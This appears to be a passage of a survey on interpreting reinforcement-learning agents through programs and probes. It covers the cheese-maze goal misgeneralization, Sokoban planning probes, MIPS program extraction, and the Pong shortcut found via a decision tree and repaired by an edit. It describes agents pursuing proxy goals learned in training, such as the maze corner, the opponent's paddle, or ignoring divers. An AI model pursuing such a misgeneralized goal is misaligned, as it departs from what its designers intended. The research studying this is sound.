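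### The corner or the cheese

A network's goal can be as ambiguous as its memory. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated mouse, controlled by a network with no memory, to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

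Two programs could describe this mouse's behaviour. One takes the next step on the shortest route to the cheese, and the other takes the next step on the shortest route to the upper right corner. They make identical moves in the training mazes and in any number of new mazes of the same kind. If the programming language has a word for cheese but none for the corner, the search can return only the first program, which matches what the designer hoped the mouse would learn but is a false description of what it learned.

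A few unusual mazes would expose the mistake, but averaging over all the mazes could hide it. If 2% of the test mazes had the cheese somewhere else and all mazes took equally long, the cheese program's overall agreement would fall by at most two percentage points. Researchers therefore have to report agreement on the unusual mazes separately.

In a second experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained the mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials it went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. A program written in a language with a single symbol for "yellow line" could not have predicted this, because the language could not distinguish following the colour from following the shape.

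The maze runner in the replay studies is less likely to have such a habit, because its training varied the goal's position as well as the walls. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the cheese maze, finds that this family of training methods is more resistant to the problem than training on randomly drawn mazes.

Moving the cheese shows where the mouse goes, but not what its network represents along the way. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the internals of 15 similar networks, each with about 3.5 million parameters. It concentrates on one that was trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 region at the upper right of the maze. Eleven of this network's channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the maze, track the cheese's position.

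To test whether the channels that track the cheese also affect the mouse's moves, the study copied their activity from a second maze, with the cheese in a different place, and pasted it into the network while it was working on the first maze. This could steer the mouse towards the cheese's position in the second maze, but not for every position. When the copied activity came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the upper right, where the cheese had been in training.

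"It goes to the corner" and "it goes to the cheese" are both incomplete accounts of this network. It has a record of the cheese's position that influences its route but does not always override its tendency to head for the corner. A behavioural program might use a rule such as "go to the cheese if it is near your route, otherwise go to the corner". That rule could predict the moves well, but an engineer could not learn from it which part of the network to change to make the mouse go to the cheese more often.

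A single network can contain two different goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun, with the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. The actor, the part of the network that chooses moves, learned to move right. The critic, the part that estimates future reward, learned to assign high value to a location. Because the critic doesn't choose moves, a program fitted to the moves describes only the actor.

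### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a warehouse. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck, and a good player has to think several pushes ahead. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) explored whether a network could learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. The agent, DRC, has a memory but no simulator for trying out moves.

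In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a DRC agent's memory using probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which a box would next move off it. Together, these predictions map the route the agent will take and the routes along which it will push the boxes.

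Tracking this map while the agent worked on a level showed the plan forming step by step, much like a bidirectional search, which extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. The agent appeared to extend many paths at once.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, for instance, they added the activity pattern for "the agent will not step here" to squares on the short route and encouraged the first step of the long one. Such changes altered the agent's behaviour as the new plan implied. The plan therefore helps cause the agent's moves, and is not just something an observer can calculate from the board.

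A large enough table of rules could contain every move the network makes. Suppose a level has 30 open squares and four boxes. There are 27,405 ways to place the boxes and 26 squares left for the agent, so a table with 712,530 entries covers every position. The entry for the current position might be "push right". It would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the push is the first of six, which target the box is going to, or which other route the agent has rejected.

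A table with one move per board also goes wrong when the agent gets extra computation before it acts. Bush and colleagues found that the ability to benefit from this computation appeared in training at the same time as the internal plans. The agent can therefore make one move if it has to act at once and a better one on the same board if it waits first, and the table cannot match both. This is the same limit as the memoryless ceiling, except that the memory the table lacks holds an unfinished plan instead of a record of the past.

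### When the moves are enough

An agent's internals may not matter to someone who only wants to know what it will do. For example, a short program that correctly predicted the choices of Koul and colleagues' Pong agent would be an accurate account of its behaviour. Adding the agent's hundreds of memory codes would make the program longer without changing its predictions.

Behavioural tests also exposed the mouse's preference for the corner. Langosco and colleagues found it just by moving the cheese, without looking inside the network. Looking inside can also fail, as it did with the mice that went to the wrong corner, and it takes much more work than running a program on new mazes.

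I think this reply is right about prediction, provided the tests include the situations that matter, but it is hard to know which situations those are. The experimenters knew to move the cheese because they had deliberately kept it in one place during training. If a network's training had some regularity that went unnoticed, nobody might think of the right test. Finding that a network tracks a position or stores a plan helps experimenters choose what to change next, and can reveal a planned move before the agent makes it. A program that maps the current screen to the current move provides neither benefit, however accurate it is.

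### Programs recovered from inside a network

It makes sense to derive a program from the network's internal states if the program is meant to describe the network's own computation. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that does this for small recurrent networks. MIPS trains a network on a task, converts the network's memory into whole numbers, builds a finite-state machine from them, and searches for a formula that reproduces the machine's table, which it outputs as a Python program.

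A simple case shows the idea. Suppose a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether it has received an odd number of ones. If its memory always settles close to one of two points, we can label them 0 and 1 and record what each new digit does:

| Memory | Next digit | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The shortest formula for this table is "exclusive or", which makes the new memory 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. Someone who worked only from the network's answers might instead write a program that counts all the ones and checks whether the total is odd. Both programs give the same answers, but only the first describes how the network works, because the network never stores a total.

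Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 algorithmic tasks that a recurrent network can learn, such as adding binary numbers. MIPS found a correct program for 32 of them, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4 solved 30, working from the tasks without a network to inspect. Newer language models would surely do better on such tasks, but programs they wrote this way would not be descriptions of what a network computes.

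These tasks are far smaller than playing a game, and each has an exact algorithm. MIPS also depends on being able to map the network's memory to whole numbers. The maze runner's memory may have no such structure, and forcing the conversion can lose a lot, as with the Breakout machine, which is missing the fire button.

For larger networks, researchers can describe one component at a time. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) does this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words each word draws on. Fewer than 1,000 programs cover the heads of three language models, and the median overlap between a program's pattern and the head's real one reaches 70% at best. The programs come from the heads' behaviour, not directly from their weights, so each one could still match a head for the wrong reason. But a head has a much narrower function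 than a whole agent, and a program can replace it inside the network. The study replaces 25% of the heads this way and measures the effect on the model, which tests how well the programs do the heads' work. A similar experiment on the cheese-seeking mouse would replace the eleven channels with a program that computes the cheese's position, then check whether the mouse still takes the same routes.

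## Using the program to predict, verify and correct an agent

People can use a program for an agent to predict the agent's next move, prove that some bad outcome never happens, or change a rule that looks wrong. How well they predict moves depends on how easily they can follow the program. Proofs and edits apply to the program, so they may not carry over to the agent if it is still a network.

### Following one move and reading the whole program

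A policy is simulatable if a person can work out its actions by hand. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguished how hard it is to work out the action for a single state from how hard it is to read the entire policy. A balanced decision tree with 64 leaves has 63 tests, but any one move uses only six of them. Predicting a move is therefore easy, but checking whether the tree ever does anything dangerous may require reading all 63 tests.

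In a linear policy, every move uses every number. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* prints one for the task in which a car has to build up speed to leave a valley. It gives each action a score, and the car takes the action with the highest:

```
push left     0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
do nothing   -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.63
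push right   -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the car pushes right. At the same position with velocity −0.02, they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Both times it pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up speed. Anyone with a calculator can compute these scores, but few people would see the strategy just by reading the nine numbers.

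### Timing 40,000 policies

The same 2025 study measured both kinds of simulatability without human participants. It used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following one move, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. The researchers distilled about 40,000 policies from existing networks: roughly 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for four Atari games. They compared linear policies, ordinary decision trees, trees that test combinations of features, and small neural networks.

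They first had to rewrite every policy as plain Python that performs one operation after another, which they call unfolding. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same scores whatever their size, even when one tree had 4 nodes and another had 128. The software used to run a policy can easily hide such differences. When Kohler and colleagues timed INTERPRETER's trees, they ran several times faster as plain Python than in a standard machine-learning library.

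Simply copying the teacher's own episodes gave worse policies than DAgger on the control tasks and robots, as the earlier argument about accumulating mistakes suggests. The researchers did not try simple copying on Atari. The Atari teacher estimates the value of each action, and Q-DAgger's weighting gave the best results there. This fits the earlier guess that the weighting helps when those estimates are good, although each method had only five runs. Even with the best method, the copies for Atari and the robots performed worse than their teachers on average.

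No type of policy was best on every measure or in every task. Trees were simpler than neural networks when measured by the time taken to choose an action, but a network could be simpler than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. A small neural network gave the best balance between return and simplicity in a spacecraft-landing task, and a tree did so in Pong. No policy reached the target score in Seaquest, which has 180 input features. The number of input features was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to choose an action.

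These measurements are useful for comparing thousands of policies but are only a rough guide to human effort. The researchers defend them partly by noting that the ranking by time agrees with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier than equations. Those studies concerned models that classify data, not agents, and the ranking by size does not always agree with them. A computer also multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, which a person cannot do. Replacing `s[1]` with `velocity` makes a program longer in bytes but easier to read.

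### Having a language model explain the program

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, used a language model in place of a human reader. GPT-4 describes a program in ordinary language, and a second copy of GPT-4 tries to rebuild the program from the description. A third copy rejects descriptions that contain programming jargon, so that the first cannot simply dictate the code. For n programs, the score is

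LINT = (1/n) Σ_π B(π, R(E(π))),

where E(π) is the explanation of program π, R rebuilds a program from it, and B measures how similarly the two programs behave. Each program gets five attempts at reconstruction, and the best one counts.

They tested this on 20 programs for a small strategy game, then made the programs harder to read by adding lines that do nothing:

| Version of the program | Same action as the reconstruction |
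|---|---|
| Original | 94% |
| 10 useless lines added | 87% |
| 23 useless lines added | 73% |

Another program picked at random from the same 20 also matched the original in 73% of states, so by this measure, adding 23 useless lines made GPT-4's explanations no better than a random pick. For ten programs written by people, the match rate stayed higher, falling from 98% to 85%, even though the researchers added up to 71 useless lines.

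The score moves in the right direction, but a useless line may confuse GPT-4 more or less than a person. Bashir and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the program, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. A high score also doesn't require a perfect reconstruction. In one of their examples, the rebuilt program has an instruction in a different loop, and it behaves like the original only because the player can't afford anything else at that point in the game.

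A more basic limit applies to programs fitted to a network. The score is calculated without the network, so a program whose explanation of every move was false could still get a perfect score.

### Making a tree shorter

Another approach is to cut down a large tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, distilled from networks for control tasks and simulated robots. It merges neighbouring leaves that output the same action, which does not change the policy. Its most successful method then counts how often the policy visits each node during play, removes a batch of the least visited nodes, and plays again. If the return has fallen too far, the method restores the batch and tries removing each half separately.

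Two limits control how far the return may fall. Suppose the original tree scores 500, and the researchers allow a loss of 25 points per step and 100 points overall. If the current tree scores 450, the next must score at least 425, and no later tree may score below 400.

These are some of the trees from one run on the landing task:

| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
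| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 29 | 185.3 |

The 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the original's return and did better than a tree four times its size. Returns had standard deviations of about 90 to 165 points across episodes, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, stopping at the first sharp drop in return would have missed the most useful tree.

Pruning by visits can make a tree less useful for predicting the agent, because it first tries to remove the nodes for rare situations, which a reader is least likely to learn about by watching the agent play. The researchers also concede that a larger tree with clear features can be easier to read than a smaller one, and they leave user studies to future work.

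### What people have been asked

Kohler and colleagues showed 19 machine-learning practitioners four policies for Pong, each from a different method, including INTERPRETER. The practitioners rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could tell which features mattered, whether they could follow how the policy used them, how much they trusted the policy, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER got the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust.

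This is evidence that practitioners liked the format, but not that they understood the policy. The questionnaire included the instruction "You do not have to carefully read them" and did not test whether participants could predict what the agent would do in a given state. One of the other policies consisted of long polynomials, so a short list of `if` statements would look good by comparison, even to someone who had misread the list. High trust may even be a bad sign if the program is wrong. In the search-and-rescue study described earlier, participants could not reliably identify false statements in explanations written by GPT-4.

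Other papers claim interpretability without testing people at all. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, train programs directly for reward. Their program for balancing a pole on a cart has a single test:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*speed - 6.6*angle - 2.3*turning > 0:
    push left
else:
    push right
```

The program earns the maximum score, and its main idea, pushing right if the pole leans right, is easy to find. But when the cart and pole are still and the cart is in the centre, the program also pushes right if the pole leans left by less than about 1.4 degrees. A reader would have to do the arithmetic to notice this. The researchers leave human-centred evaluation to future work and warn that people may trust a policy too much because its code is readable. *Scheduling That Speaks*, a second paper from May 2026 by the same three researchers, trains programs to schedule factory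 jobs. It describes the programs as understandable to humans, but also leaves studies with human subjects as a valuable future step.

A study of prediction would also have to compare people's answers with the network's actual moves. Suppose people follow a program correctly 95% of the time, and the program agrees with the network in 90% of states. If the two kinds of error are independent, people will predict the network's move about 86% of the time, or slightly more if some of their mistakes happen to match it. Checking their answers against the program instead would give 95% and miss the program's errors.

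### How a readable policy exposed the Pong shortcut

The best example of a readable policy revealing something useful comes from Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that turn a list of objects into relations, such as the distance between two objects, and use those relations to choose actions. They trained a small network to choose the actions, then used VIPER to convert the network into a decision tree.

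When the researchers followed one of the tree's decisions in Pong, they found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The tree made little use of the ball's position. They noticed only then that the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, with a correlation above 99% between their vertical positions. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

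To test this, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The tree agents' scores fell to the level of random play, as did those of ordinary networks trained on the screen's pixels. This shows that the tree had revealed a shortcut in the game that other agents also relied on. It does not show that the tree described its own teacher correctly, because the pixel networks were trained separately and were not the tree's teachers.

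Removing the opponent could also confuse a network just because the screen looks strange, but agents play worse even when the opponent stays visible and only stops moving, as in the version described earlier.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agents played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In the normal game, they scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use the opponent's position, so the shortcut had given no advantage.

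### Repairing the program without retraining

Kohler and colleagues repaired the same flaw by editing a line of code. In the INTERPRETER program for Pong described earlier, one of the six tests uses the opponent's height:

```
before:  if Enemy.y <= 0.25: return "LEFT"
after:   if Ball.y <= 0.25:  return "LEFT"
```

Without retraining, the edited program played as well as before in the normal game and no longer did worse when the opponent stopped moving.

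The edit works because the two heights are nearly the same in the normal game, so replacing one with the other changes few moves there. "LEFT" moves the paddle down, and a small `y` means high on the screen, so the edited rule moves the paddle down when the ball is high on the opponent's side, which can take the paddle away from the ball. The edit's success does not explain why the rule has this form, but a person can fix the flaw without knowing the reason.

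Kohler and colleagues' second edit changed the agent's goal. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and is supposed to rescue divers, but the game rewards shooting enemies and gives nothing for picking up a diver. The program had copied the teacher's behaviour correctly, and neither brought divers back to the surface. The edit deliberately made the program depart from the teacher by adding a test of a diver's position at the top of the program. If the test succeeds, the submarine goes up. The share of games in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

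### Easier games that agents fail

Agents probably learn similar shortcuts in games other than Pong. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on changed versions of 17 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. For example, the cars stand still in one version of Freeway, and the dangerous monkeys and coconuts are gone from one version of Kangaroo. Every type of agent scored significantly worse overall across the roughly 30 variations, although one type of network, IMPALA, stayed above human level on average.

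Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people to check that the changes did not make the games harder. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version for 15 minutes each. The researchers report that people adapted far better than the agents. The participants played the games themselves and did not try to predict an agent, so the study cannot show whether a program helps people foresee the agents' failures.

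The object-based agents of Delfosse and colleagues lost the least, about 20%. So agents with readable concepts also learn shortcuts, but a reader has some chance of finding them. A low score in a changed game shows that something is wrong, but not what. In Pong, the tree showed the researchers which feature to test.

### The network stays the same

Kohler and colleagues edited their program, but this did not change the network it was derived from. If that network relied on the opponent's paddle, it still does. Anyone who wants to keep using a network can use the program to identify a possible flaw, but then has to test the network for it and retrain if necessary.

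Proofs have the same limit. For example, Bastani and colleagues' proof about simplified Pong covers only their repaired tree and their mathematical model of the game. A proof about a program that reads a list of objects also assumes that the list is correct. To extend such a proof to the teacher, one would have to show that the teacher and the program choose the same action in every state the program can reach from the allowed starting points. If they start in the same state and always agree, they go through the same states.

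Testing a sample of states is not enough. If the program and the network agree in all of 20,000 independently sampled states, we can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 3/20,000, or 0.015%. At that rate, a 1,000-step episode would still have a 14% chance of containing a disagreement, and the disagreements could all be in the dangerous states that the proof was meant to cover.

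Researchers can sometimes verify a network directly. The 2025 comparison of distilled policies did this for its small neural networks, using 500 randomly generated questions per task. In the landing task, a useful question would be whether the policy pushes the spacecraft downward in any state close to the ground. If the solver finds no such state, the policy cannot make that mistake. However, verification time rose steeply with network size, and these networks were tiny compared with those that play Atari. The answers also concern single actions, so they do not prove that the spacecraft lands safely.

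"Verification" can also mean much less than a proof. *Scheduling That Speaks* illustrates policy verification with a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions, in which states with the same chosen action tend to lie close together. The plot may help a reader understand the program, but it cannot rule out a bad decision.

The problem disappears if the program replaces the network, because the proof or edit then applies to the agent that acts. However, the program can perform worse than the network. In Hu and colleagues' *DiPRL* experiments, VIPER's trees averaged 0.55 on a task with a key and a door and 164 on a landing task, while their teacher averaged 0.97 and 283. Programs trained directly for reward averaged 0.95 and 260. Replacing the network is also more realistic for games than it used to be, because language models can now write strong Atari programs without a teacher.

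Even then, the final program itself has to be checked, because testing the model it was extracted from can miss its failures. One method that Hu and colleagues compared trains a weighted mixture of many programs, then keeps only the most likely one. On a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, the mixture scored 363 and the program extracted from it scored −506. Further training raised the program's score only to −224.
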